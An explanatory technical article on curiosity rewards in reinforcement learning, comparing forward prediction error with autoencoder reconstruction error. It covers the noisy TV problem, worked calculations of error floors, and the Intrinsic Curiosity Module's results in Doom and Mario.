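# Reconstruction error and prediction error as curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

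## The two curiosity rewards and the problem of random observations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, such as a camera image or the screen of a video game, and chooses an action a_t. The environment then returns the next observation, o_{t+1}, and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, usually counting later rewards for less than earlier ones.

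Curiosity rewards here are rewards that the agent computes from the errors of its own models, regardless of its progress on a task. The better-known kind uses the error of a forward model, which predicts the next observation. The other uses the error of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an observation into a short code and rebuild it from that code. Both errors tend to be large on unfamiliar observations and to shrink with training, so either can be used to reward exploration. However, the two rewards behave quite differently when the environment contains randomness.

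### Sparse rewards and what an intrinsic reward adds

A policy improves only from rewards that the agent receives. Random actions soon earn some reward in a game whose score changes every few seconds, but they may earn none for a long time when rewards are sparse. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room map in the shooting game Doom where the only reward, a single point, comes from finding a vest. An optimal policy needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room, and the episode stops after 2,100 steps. An agent that turns and walks at random will rarely get there, and until it does, every policy it tries scores zero. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is harder still. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes its rewards as hundreds of steps apart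 even under optimal play.

Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, relates the difficulty to the older exploration–exploitation dilemma. A gambler who settles early on the slot machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying all the machines equally wastes most of the attempts. An agent with sparse rewards is worse off than the gambler because it has not yet received any reward to guide its choice.

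An intrinsic reward is a reward that the agent computes from its own models, and it fills the gap between payments from the task. The usual arrangement is a weighted sum:

r_t = r_t^e + β r_t^i

Here r_t^e is the extrinsic reward from the task, r_t^i is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. Some experiments drop the extrinsic reward and train on curiosity alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a nine-room maze with one reward at the far end. With the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

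The simplest intrinsic reward is based on a count. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, a bonus of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s) is largest for new states and shrinks with each return. Counting works in a small grid but fails on images, because almost no image recurs pixel for pixel and nearly every count stays at one. The paper on random network distillation points out that neural networks tend to make much smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. A model's error can therefore serve as a measure of novelty that, unlike a count, also recognises near-duplicates. When the agent visits a place, its model trains on what it found there. The method works only if this training lowers the error, because the smaller reward gives the policy a reason to go elsewhere.

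### Guessing an observation and rebuilding it

Forward prediction error is the distance between the next observation, or its features, and a guess made from the current observation and action alone:

r = ‖φ(o_{t+1}) − f(φ(o_t), a_t)‖²

The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, its features. In the simplest case φ changes nothing and the features are the raw pixels, but more often φ is a neural network with a much shorter output. The forward model f takes the features of the current observation and the action a_t, and predicts the features of the next observation. The squared double bars denote the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Burda and colleagues derive this formula from a more general one, the surprisal −log p(φ(o_{t+1}) | o_t, a_t), which is large when the model gave a low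 probability to the features that followed. If the model's probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction, surprisal reduces to the squared distance, apart from constants.

Reconstruction error compares an observation with a copy of itself:

r = ‖o_{t+1} − D(E(o_{t+1}))‖²

The encoder E maps the observation to a code, z = E(o_{t+1}), and the decoder D maps the code back to an image of the original size. Squared distance is one way to compare the two images. In *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026) use one minus the structural similarity index, a standard score of how alike two images are. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) add a perceptual term to the pixel difference. Both groups also compute a forward prediction error in the same agent. Yamani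 and colleagues call the reconstruction error novelty and the prediction error surprise.

The agent can compute either reward only after o_{t+1} arrives, since both formulas compare a prediction or reconstruction with it. The two rewards differ in the information available to the model. The forward model predicts from o_t and a_t, so if the outcome is random, it cannot match every outcome, however long it is trained. The encoder receives o_{t+1} itself and is constrained only by the limited code it can pass on.

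Suppose a robot repeatedly tosses a coin and photographs the result, and that all photographs of heads look alike, as do all photographs of tails. The forward model will keep making errors on every toss, however long it trains. The autoencoder can reconstruct each photograph if its code has room for one bit, which records heads or tails. A still wall covered in fine print can be easier for the forward model than for the autoencoder. A forward model that works on pixels can copy the current image, since the next one will be the same, but the autoencoder has to fit all the print into its code and may blur it however often the robot looks.

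Unlike the prediction error, the reconstruction error doesn't depend on o_t or a_t, because it is computed from each observation separately. If a robot pushes a familiar cup and the cup ends up in a familiar place by an unexpected route, the reconstruction error is zero when the autoencoder has already learned to reconstruct both images.

An autoencoder can also supply the features φ for a forward model, as in the work of Zarifis and colleagues. The resulting reward is still a forward prediction error, because the model predicts the outcome before it occurs.

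### Autoencoders, variational autoencoders and KL divergence

Training an autoencoder means adjusting E and D together to lower the reconstruction error on observations the agent has already collected. The images are the targets, so training needs no labels. The code between E and D is the latent bottleneck, where "latent" means that the code is internal to the model and not part of the data. If the bottleneck is too wide, the autoencoder can learn simply to copy its input, and *Beyond Surprise* (2023) notes that such a network may reconstruct even white noise with low error. For this reason, Zarifis and colleagues leave out skip connections, the shortcuts that many image networks run from encoder to decoder, so that everything the decoder receives has come through the bottleneck.

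A variational autoencoder, or VAE, limits the code in a different manner. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling described it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Instead of a single code, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|o), usually a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

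L(o) = E_{z∼q(z|o)}[−log p(o|z)] + KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z))

The E in front of the bracket means an average over draws of z, not the encoder. The bracketed term is small when the decoder, given z, assigns a high probability to the original observation. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains that with bell-curve decoder outputs, this term becomes the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction, and that the assumed width of the bell curve sets how heavily this distance counts relative to the other term. The other term penalizes codes far from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution that does not depend on the observation. The prior is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

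KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute KL(q ‖ p), take the logarithm of the ratio q(z)/p(z) and average it over draws from q. The result is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise, in nats for natural logarithms and in bits for logarithms to base 2. For the usual bell curves it has an exact formula:

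KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1)

A code number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the VAE's KL penalty and gives the decoder no information about the image, because the encoder would produce the same distribution for any image. A code number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 confines the value to a narrow range and adds about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, to the penalty. The VAE therefore penalizes information in the code, whereas an ordinary autoencoder only restricts the code's length. Some curious agents use the KL penalty as an intrinsic reward, called the latent KL reward. This reward is large when an observation moves the code's distribution far from the prior, and it does not necessarily rise and fall with the quality of the reconstruction.

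### Schmidhuber's reward and the noisy TV

Rewarding a controller for its model's errors goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). A world model learns how observations change when the agent acts and predicts the next observation, and the controller receives a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Because the model keeps learning, its predictions for the current situation usually improve, the reward fades, and the controller moves on to situations that the model still predicts badly. Schmidhuber called this loss of reward boredom. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) writes the reward as the distance between the predicted and the actual next state, and treats later versions in learned feature spaces as instances of the same idea.

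Schmidhuber raised the objection himself the same year. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he warned that in a non-deterministic environment the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the model keeps failing there and the controller keeps being rewarded for it. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he observed that the original scheme had optimistically assumed the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. That assumption fails when the observations are random or when the predictor is too weak to learn the pattern in them.

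The 2010 review illustrates the point with two places that should be equally boring to an agent. An agent that stays in the dark soon predicts everything, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise can predict nothing, but neither has anything left to learn. A reward based on forward prediction error nevertheless falls to zero in the dark room and continues indefinitely at the screen.

The screen is now known as the noisy TV, a source of endless random observations that can hold a curious agent's attention although nothing can be learned from it. Burda and colleagues later put one into their maze and saw learning slow drastically. They explain that even a perfect model of a random transition leaves an expected surprisal equal to the transition's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is, so the agent will seek out the transitions with the most entropy. Pathak and colleagues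 give a natural example, leaves moving in a breeze, whose exact positions no practical model will predict and which make no difference to the agent.

### Error that training can remove and error that it cannot

Reducible error is the part of a model's error that falls with more data. Irreducible error is the part that remains however much data the model trains on. Many papers speak instead of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. For the forward model a short calculation separates the two parts. Write m for the average of φ(o_{t+1}) over everything that could follow from o_t and a_t, and f for the model's guess. Holding φ fixed, the expected reward is:

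E‖φ(o_{t+1}) − f‖² = ‖m − f‖² + E‖φ(o_{t+1}) − m‖²

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average average to zero. Training can reduce ‖m − f‖² to zero by moving the guess to m, but it cannot reduce the other term, which is the variance of the outcome. Bhaskara and Wang call the corresponding quantity in their formulation the irreducible noise floor. For example, if a single pixel turns black (0) or white (1) with equal chance, the best guess is grey (0.5), and the squared error is always 0.25.

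In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four causes of high error: too little relevant data, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the capacity or information for the task, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the shortage of data is a good reason to explore.

An ordinary autoencoder has no random target, because its target is its own input. Its irreducible error comes from limited capacity, because the code cannot carry every detail. The minimum forward prediction error therefore depends on how uncertain the future is, while the minimum reconstruction error depends on how much of the observation's detail does not fit through the bottleneck. White noise raises both, since independent random pixels have no pattern that a short code could exploit. A random choice among a few familiar pictures raises only the minimum forward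 prediction error.

### Where the randomness enters

Observations can be random in different ways. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as o′ = g(s′, a) + ε, where s′ is the new state of the environment, g is a fixed rule for how that state appears after action a, and ε is noise unrelated to how the environment works. Randomness can enter through s′ or ε, and the agent may or may not be able to influence it.

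When a transition between ordinary states is random, the agent can't predict which next state s′ will follow. For example, a door may open at random onto a kitchen or a hallway, or an opponent in a game may move left or right. Each possible s′ is still a normal, learnable image.

Sensor noise enters through ε and affects every observation. If it is equally strong everywhere, it raises the pixel error by roughly the same amount wherever the agent goes, so it does not make one place more attractive than another. Heavy noise can still obscure the differences in error that should guide exploration.

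Noise is a bigger problem when the agent can switch it on, because the policy can learn to do so. Hou and colleagues call this action-triggered noise and give the example of an agent with a remote control that turns on a TV when it presses a button. They distinguish this from a TV that is already running. An agent that can walk over and look at a running TV also has some control over its exposure to noise, but the remote lets it produce new errors at any time with a single action.

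An exploration reward should fade in all these situations once the agent has learned what there is to learn. Forward prediction error and reconstruction error have different minimum values, so they may fade on different kinds of randomness. Fading alone is not enough, since a reward of zero everywhere would meet that requirement without encouraging any exploration. The reward must also respond to what the agent has yet to learn. Reconstruction error can miss an unexpected event made up of familiar images, while forward prediction error can miss whatever φ discards before the forward model makes its prediction.

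## A worked example: what each error settles at on five kinds of observation

A single formula gives the lowest value that either reward can reach, and a few invented images show where the two differ. The numbers in the five cases below are illustrative calculations, not measurements from any published system.

### One formula for both rewards

The earlier split of forward prediction error into a reducible and an irreducible part extends to reconstruction error. Write x for the next observation o_{t+1}, as a list of pixel values, and y for the information from which a model has to produce its version of x. For the forward model, y is the pair (o_t, a_t). For an autoencoder's decoder, y is the code z, which the encoder computed from o_{t+1} itself. The model's output is f(y), and its expected squared error splits into two parts:

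E‖x − f(y)‖² = E‖x − E[x | y]‖² + E‖E[x | y] − f(y)‖²

E stands for an average here, and E[x | y] is the average of x over all the occasions on which the model receives the same y. The term E‖x − E[x | y]‖² is the conditional variance of x given y, summed over the pixels, and the other term is the model error, the only part that training f can reduce. With an ideal model, forward prediction error therefore settles at the variance of o_{t+1} left over given (o_t, a_t), and reconstruction error at the variance left over given z. (If the target is a fixed function of the model's input, as in random network distillation, no variance is left over at all.)

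The environment determines what (o_t, a_t) reveals about the next observation. The code z is different, because training shapes the encoder too and so decides which information reaches the decoder. For a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add, the best choice is known exactly. A set of images varies along many directions, each of them a pattern of pixels that brighten and darken together, and principal component analysis (PCA) ranks these directions by variance. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, restates the classic result that a linear autoencoder trained on squared error keeps the top-ranked directions. If the variances are λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_d and the code has room for k numbers, the lowest possible error is

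λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … + λ_d

The decoder can produce the average image without information from the code, so only variation around the average uses the code's capacity. If the code omits a direction of variation, the decoder's best output along that direction is the mean. Asperti (2020) explains in *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* that all the variance along that direction then becomes reconstruction error.

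Asperti also reports a pattern in deeper networks that supports using the formula beyond the linear case. Across many architectures and datasets, reconstructed images varied less than the originals, and the missing variance roughly equalled the mean squared error. The exceptions were very large, densely connected networks that overfitted. Asperti was still looking for a general explanation, but the formula provides one for ideal decoders. When a decoder outputs E[x | z], the error equals the variance of the originals minus the variance of the reconstructions. The near-equality in practice suggests that trained decoders come fairly close to this average.

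An autoencoder's reducible error includes a part that the forward model's lacks, the error from an out-of-date code. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) isolate this part for autoencoders trained on the internal activations of a changing language model. They write the error of a linear autoencoder as tr[(I − P)Σ], where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, P is the projection onto the directions in the code, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. If P_0 was the best projection for the old data and P is the best for the new, keeping the old code adds an error of tr[(P − P_0)Σ], which is never negative. In their experiments, fine-tuning the autoencoders on the changed activations removed most of the extra reconstruction error. A curious agent relies on the same extra error when it enters an unfamiliar place. The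 old code reconstructs the new images poorly, and retraining reduces the error.

### Eight pictures in random order

Suppose a TV shows one of eight pictures at each step, with equal chances and regardless of the picture before. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each picture be a vector of length 1 at right angles to the other seven, as when no two pictures light up the same pixel. The forward model's best guess is the average of all eight, a faint overlay in which each picture has an eighth of its brightness. Whichever picture appears, its squared distance from this guess is

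(7/8)² + 7 × (1/8)² = 0.875

An untrained model that predicts a blank screen has an error of 1, and training reduces it only to 0.875. The agent receives that 0.875 as reward at every step it watches. With N pictures, the error after training is 1 − 1/N, which is already 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.999 for a thousand pictures.

The encoder receives the picture that the decoder has to rebuild. Eight such pictures vary around their average along seven directions, just as three points always lie in a plane, and the variance along each direction is 1/8. A linear autoencoder with seven code numbers can therefore reach an error of 0, while one with only three omits four directions and has an average error of 4/8, or 0.5. So the reconstruction reward can fall to 0 on a random TV if the code is large enough. The latent KL reward would persist, because a code that identifies which of the eight pictures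 appeared always carries three bits. With a thousand pictures, a code of 32 numbers would leave almost all of the variance unexplained, for an error of 0.967.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, built a test environment with a close counterpart to this TV. A coloured shape jumps at every step to a random position, which is visible in the image but impossible to predict. They trained small networks to read the shape's attributes from the internal state of DreamerV3, a world model that learns by reconstructing its observations. The networks recovered the random position almost perfectly, whereas a constant guess would have had a squared error of about 0.07. The reconstruction objective had therefore led DreamerV3 to encode the position even though it was of no use in predicting anything.

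### Static, and detail that stands still

When static replaces the pictures, each of the 1,000 pixels is drawn anew at every step, independently of the others, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best guess is the mean, a uniform grey, so the forward error is 1,000. Because the pixels are independent and have the same variance, the static varies equally along all 1,000 directions. A linear code of 32 numbers can remove the variance along 32 of them, which leaves a reconstruction error of 968.

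Training the code doesn't reduce the error on static, because any 32 directions capture white noise as well as any others. An out-of-date code therefore adds nothing to the error, which is 968 at every visit. An autoencoder of this size barely reduces the reward for watching white noise.

Bhaskara and Wang tested a prediction-error agent on this kind of static. Half the cells in their 30-by-30 grid show a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show a new random pattern at each visit. Each random pixel has variance 0.25, so the summed variance is 50. They measure error as distance, not squared distance, so the floor is √50, or about 7.07. A linear autoencoder with 32 code numbers would settle at about 6.5 on the same static. The agent spent 11.2% of its early steps in the half with fixed patterns, and almost none by step 15,000. Its model finished with an error of about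 7.1 on those fixed patterns, no better than an untrained model.

Next, suppose an agent walks through a very large building where each wall has its own fixed pattern of 1,000 pixels, drawn as randomly as the static. While the agent faces one wall, the next frame is the same as the current one, so a forward model that copies its input has an error near 0. The model errs only when the agent turns to a wall whose pattern the model could not have predicted.

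The autoencoder receives the same kind of images as before, and keeping them still does not make them easier to compress. When there are too many walls to memorise, the error remains 968 on every frame, so an agent rewarded for it has a lasting incentive to stare at the wall. With only 33 walls, the patterns would vary around their average along at most 32 directions, and a code of 32 numbers could represent them all.

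Independent pixels are an extreme case, because neighbouring pixels in most photographs resemble each other and a short code captures much of the variation. Images of gravel, foliage and fine print are closer to this case than images of a plain corridor.

### A new scene and a new transition

Curiosity rewards are meant to draw the agent to observations that are unfamiliar but learnable. Suppose a new room differs from the average image by a squared distance of 100, along a direction that the code does not yet include, and the same action always leads into it. If both models at first output the average image, both errors start at 100. If training after each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the output and the actual image, each squared error is multiplied by 0.81 per visit. It falls to about 12 after ten visits and 1.5 after twenty, and eventually approaches 0.

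The two rewards still differ in timing. A forward model that has already learned that rooms are static makes nearly all of its error on the step into the room, which encourages the agent to leave and enter again. The autoencoder has a high error on every frame that shows the room until it has learned to reconstruct it, which encourages the agent to stay and look around.

In the last case, every image is familiar and only the connection between two of them is new. A slide projector shows the same eight pictures as the TV and has a button that always switches it from the third picture to the seventh. The agent has never pressed the button, so the forward model predicts that the third picture will stay. The two pictures are vectors of length 1 at right angles, which makes the squared distance between them 2. The prediction error is therefore 2 on the first press, and it falls to 0 as the model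 learns what the button does. The autoencoder, with seven code numbers, can already rebuild both pictures, so its error is 0 before, during and after the first press.

This is a serious omission for an agent that should learn how its actions work, since many of the useful facts about an environment concern familiar things in a new order. Forward prediction error does respond to the button, but the reward for pressing it soon falls below the reward for watching a random TV. At the same learning rate as before, the button's reward has dropped to 0.86 after four presses, while the TV still yields 0.875.

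### Predictable and compressible

The five cases differ in whether a model can predict the observation from o_t and a_t, and in whether the observation fits into the code. The table gives the value each error settles at and, where the error falls, its starting value.

| | Compressible | Not compressible |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | New simple room: both errors fall from 100 to 0. New transition between familiar pictures: forward error falls from 2 to 0, reconstruction error is 0 throughout. | Still, detailed walls: forward error near 0, reconstruction error 968. |
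| **Not predictable** | TV with eight pictures: forward error 0.875, reconstruction error 0 with seven code numbers. | Static: forward error 1,000, reconstruction error 968. |

Zhang and colleagues sort the features of their environment similarly. They describe its background noise as neither predictable nor reconstructable, and the random position as reconstructable but unpredictable.

Both properties depend on more than the observation itself. The TV with eight pictures moves to the right-hand column if the linear code has only three numbers. It moves to the upper row if the pictures follow a fixed playlist in which each picture determines the next. If the playlist depends on a clock that the agent cannot see, the environment contains no randomness, but the forward error stays above zero because (o_t, a_t) does not determine the next picture. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues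 point out that partial observability can trap a curious agent in the same way as true randomness.

### Sensor noise

Sensor noise of equal strength everywhere adds a constant to each reward, so it doesn't make any place more rewarding than another. If the sensor adds independent noise of variance 0.01 to each of 1,000 pixels, the forward error rises by 10 everywhere. The error of an autoencoder with 32 code numbers rises by 9.68, because the reconstruction reproduces the noise along the 32 directions in the code. The noise also raises the variance along every direction equally, so the ranking of directions doesn't change and the ideal code keeps the same ones.

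This constant bonus is harmless if the episode never ends. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, an extra 10 per step adds 1,000 to the value of every situation. But when the game will end in ten steps, the bonus adds only about 96, and that difference alone would make an agent avoid ending the game. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout. They removed the end-of-episode signal from their experiments so it would not steer the agent.

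The extra 10 from noise also varies from frame to frame, by about 0.45 if the noise follows a bell curve, so the agent needs dozens of visits to detect a true difference of 0.1 between two rooms.

The noise is misleading in the long run when its strength varies from place to place. Many cameras, for example, produce grainier images in poor light. If the variance is 0.04 in a dark corridor and 0.01 elsewhere, the forward error settles 30 higher in the corridor than in the lit rooms, and the reconstruction error settles 29 higher. The corridor then acts as a weak noisy TV, and reconstruction error resists it hardly better than forward prediction error does.

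### Competition for the code

The forward model's minimum error at a given (o_t, a_t) does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere in the building. An autoencoder uses one code for all images, so its error on one object depends on how much the other images vary and how often they appear in the training data.

A small key is visible in half of all frames. It covers 20 pixels, each of which changes in brightness by 0.2 when the key is there. The squared distance between the images with and without the key is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and the variance along this direction is a quarter of that, 0.2. A TV with 500 pixels of static, again with variance 1 per pixel, is switched on and in view for a fraction q of the frames. It adds 500 directions with variance q each. Once q exceeds 0.2, all 500 rank above the key in variance, and a linear code of 32 numbers leaves the key out.

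The decoder then draws the average, a half-bright key in every frame. The half-bright key adds an error of 0.2 whether or not the real key is there, so the reconstruction reward no longer distinguishes the two cases. The reward also makes this outcome more likely. Static that fills 32 code numbers still leaves an error of 468, which attracts the agent to the TV, raises q, and pushes smaller objects out of the code.

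If the key instead appears in only one frame in a hundred, the average image hardly contains it, so a frame that shows it has an extra error of about 0.78. That reward persists as long as the code doesn't represent the key, but it makes little difference next to the 468 from the static.

A TV can keep the key out of the code even after the TV has stopped producing any reward. Suppose the TV with eight pictures has more contrast, so that each picture has a squared length of 100, and is on for 2% of the frames. Including the change from a blank screen to a lit one, it varies along eight directions, with variances of about 0.25, slightly above the key's 0.2. A code with eight numbers then reconstructs the TV perfectly, so the TV produces no reward, but the code omits the key. A forward model that predicts such codes instead of pixels also misses the key.

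There is good evidence for this competition in trained networks. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a VAE on game images separately from the task. It reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the side walls in Doom, but not the road tiles that mattered in a car-racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber remark that unsupervised learning cannot identify what will be useful for a task.

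In Zhang and colleagues' environment, the shape covers roughly 2 to 20% of the pixels and random video frames fill the rest. DreamerV3 lost track of the shape when it imagined 15 steps ahead without new images, though the same system can represent the shape perfectly when its position is fixed and the background is plain. *Segment to Focus* (2026) shows most directly how a world model allocates its capacity. A model trained to reconstruct whole frames reproduced an irrelevant background video pixel by pixel, along with the camera shake. When the training loss counted only the pixels of the agent's body, the model reconstructed the body sharply and everything else became a vague texture.

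Other researchers have changed what the model must reconstruct. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, filter each image before encoding it and reconstruct only the regions that pass the filter. They train the filter partly by having the network infer the agent's last action, which favours the parts of the image that the agent controls. They argue that standard benchmarks hide the problem because their backgrounds are still and the relevant objects dominate the view. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) drops the decoder. In small-scale experiments, it matched Dreamer in the default setting and did substantially better with distracting objects or video backgrounds.

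These studies measured representations or task success, and none used reconstruction error as a curiosity reward. They support the claim that large, variable backgrounds displace small objects from the code. The further claim that this displacement misdirects exploration is an inference from the calculation above.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The numbers assume squared error, ideal models and a linear code. Under squared error, the best output is an average. Other measures have other best outputs, and this arithmetic does not apply to the structural and perceptual scores that some of the 2026 robot experiments use. It stays close for unsquared distance, because Bhaskara and Wang show that the error floor is then at most the square root of the summed variance.

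A real model's error also settles somewhat above the conditional variance, and the agent cannot distinguish this excess error from error caused by noise. Likewise, a forward model reaches zero error on a still wall only if it has learned to copy 1,000 pixels without loss.

The linear code is the most restrictive assumption, and it understates what autoencoders can do. Three binary digits are enough to number eight pictures, so a nonlinear autoencoder with three code numbers could bring the error on the random TV to 0, while the linear one stays at 0.5. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) gives a mathematical example of nonlinear autoencoders outperforming linear ones. Its data contain one direction that dominates the covariance and another that the covariance gives no useful information about. A linear autoencoder learns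 the dominant direction but does no better than chance on the hidden one, which a nonlinear autoencoder can learn.

On static, a nonlinear code gains much less, because independent pixels have no hidden structure to find. If each of 32 code numbers carries 5.5 bits, as in the earlier VAE example, the code holds 176 bits. For Gaussian noise on 1,000 pixels, the lowest error any encoder can reach with that many bits is about 780, according to information theory. That is well under 968, but an agent in front of the screen would still receive more than three-quarters of the reward it gets from forward prediction error.

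## Forward prediction in a learned feature space: the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and the noisy TV tests

The worked example measured forward error in pixels, so the error settled at the variance of the next image. The best-known curious agents instead predict features, φ(o_{t+1}), and their reward settles at whatever variance remains in those features given φ(o_t) and a_t. Noise therefore produces reward indefinitely if φ keeps it, and none otherwise. From 2017 on, much of the work on forward prediction was about choosing φ.

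### How the Intrinsic Curiosity Module works

Pathak and colleagues sorted the causes of change in an agent's observations into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it cannot control and that do not affect it (such as leaves in a breeze). They wanted features that represent only the first two kinds. They had a network learn these features from the agent's own actions, which avoids designing them by hand for every environment. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) consists of three networks that train together while the agent explores.

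The encoder φ turns an observation into features. In the Doom experiments, an observation is the current frame plus the three before it, each in greyscale at 42 by 42 pixels. The encoder reduces these 7,056 values to 288 numbers.

The inverse model receives φ(o_t) and φ(o_{t+1}), the features before and after a step, and predicts which action the agent took. The Doom agent can move forward, move left, move right or do nothing, so the model outputs four probabilities. The inverse loss L_I is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual action. Training adjusts both the encoder and the inverse model to lower this loss, so the encoder learns to represent whatever helps identify the action.

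The forward model f receives φ(o_t) and a_t and predicts φ(o_{t+1}). Its loss L_F is half the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, and the intrinsic reward is L_F times a scaling factor η.

Training minimises a single objective for all the parts:

−λ E[Σ_t r_t] + (1 − w) L_I + w L_F

The term with λ trains the policy to collect reward, and the inverse and forward losses train the models. Pathak's group set w to 0.2, which gives the inverse loss four times the weight of the forward loss.

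The forward loss alone would not produce useful features. If the encoder gave the same output for every image, the forward model could predict that output perfectly, and the agent would receive no curiosity reward anywhere. The inverse loss prevents this because, with constant features, the inverse model can do no better than output the overall frequency of each action. If the four actions are equally common, this gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39 nats per step. The loss can fall below this level only if the features differ between observations. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) make the same argument for squared error and use an inverse loss as the only safeguard against constant features in their world model.

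### What the action reveals, and what it does not

ICM should resist noise because the inverse loss L_I does not train the encoder to represent things that don't help the inverse model. Leaves, for example, move the same way whether the agent turns left or right, so their positions do not help. If the forward loss L_F also trains the encoder, as it does in *RIDE*'s description of ICM (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020), it pushes the encoder to leave the leaves out, because random content in the features raises L_F without lowering L_I.

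Ivashkov and colleagues tested this reasoning on very simple images. In one test, the agent's actions moved one dot while another dot moved at random. After training, nearly all the variance in the 64 features lay along two directions, matching the controlled dot's two coordinates, and the encoder did not represent the random dot. In another test, they trained a decoder afterwards to draw a triangle from the features. When the agent had no control over the triangle's rotation, the decoder drew a blob averaged over all orientations, as expected if the features contain no information about the angle. These tests evaluated representations learned from recorded data, without a curiosity reward.

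By the same reasoning, the features may lose things that matter. An approaching car gives the inverse model no more information about the agent's last action than the leaves do, so nothing guarantees that ICM's features will include the car, although Pathak's group wanted them to. A curious agent could then run into the car repeatedly without its forward model making much error. Ivashkov's group accept that such features may discard information that later tasks need, and consider this an advantage.

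The argument also requires the noise to be independent of the agent's actions, and a remote control breaks that condition. Suppose the agent can either do nothing or press a button that puts one of eight pictures on a TV at random. Neither action moves the agent, so the inverse model can distinguish them only by whether the picture changed. An encoder that processes one image at a time cannot record a change, so it has to record which picture is showing and let the inverse model compare the two. If the features only sorted the pictures into two groups of four, half of all button presses would look like doing nothing, compared with one in eight if the features identified every picture. The inverse loss therefore favors features that identify the picture, and the forward model cannot predict which picture will follow a button press.

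ICM might avoid this problem because its observations contain four successive frames, so the encoder could record only that the newest picture differs from the one before. The forward model could predict that change from the button press with few errors, so the forward loss would favour this encoding. Experiments would be needed to show whether training finds it.

### Results in Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on the Doom map with the vest. They compared it with A3C, a standard algorithm for training policies, and with a version of ICM that has no inverse model and predicts pixels. Depending on the experiment, the agent started at one of 17 places spread over the map, always in the same room 270 steps from the vest, or always in the same room 350 steps away.

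When agents started 270 steps from the vest, A3C without curiosity never found it. ICM always did, and the pixel version learned about as quickly. From 350 steps, A3C and the pixel version failed in every run, while ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of its runs, presumably two out of three, since Pathak's group ran each algorithm three times. As a check, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent found the vest. The pixel version was already slower than ICM when the starting point varied. Pathak's group suggest that the many different wall textures made the pixels hard to predict.

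In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It stopped at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross.

On the third level, the policy trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 97.5 after further training on curiosity alone. The agent could not get past a difficult point and could already predict what happened before it. This left almost no reward to learn from, and the policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak's group compare this to boredom.

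For their noise test, they replaced a fixed region covering 40% of every image (about 700 of the 1,764 pixels) with white noise and started the agent 270 steps from the vest. The pixel version, which had solved this task without noise, did much worse. ICM still solved it, with a perfect score according to the text but "most of the times" according to the plot's caption.

The result supports the claim that ICM's features leave out noise unrelated to the action. However, the noise was in every image, regardless of where the agent went or what it did. Like sensor noise of equal strength everywhere, it made no place more rewarding than another, and the agent had no TV to approach or switch on. The test therefore measured whether noise hides the useful differences in reward, not whether it attracts the agent.

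### Four feature spaces in 54 environments

A year later, Burda and colleagues, including Pathak, tested curiosity on a much larger scale, in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two tasks with simulated robots, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. In most of them, curiosity was the only reward, and the team used the game's score only to evaluate the agent.

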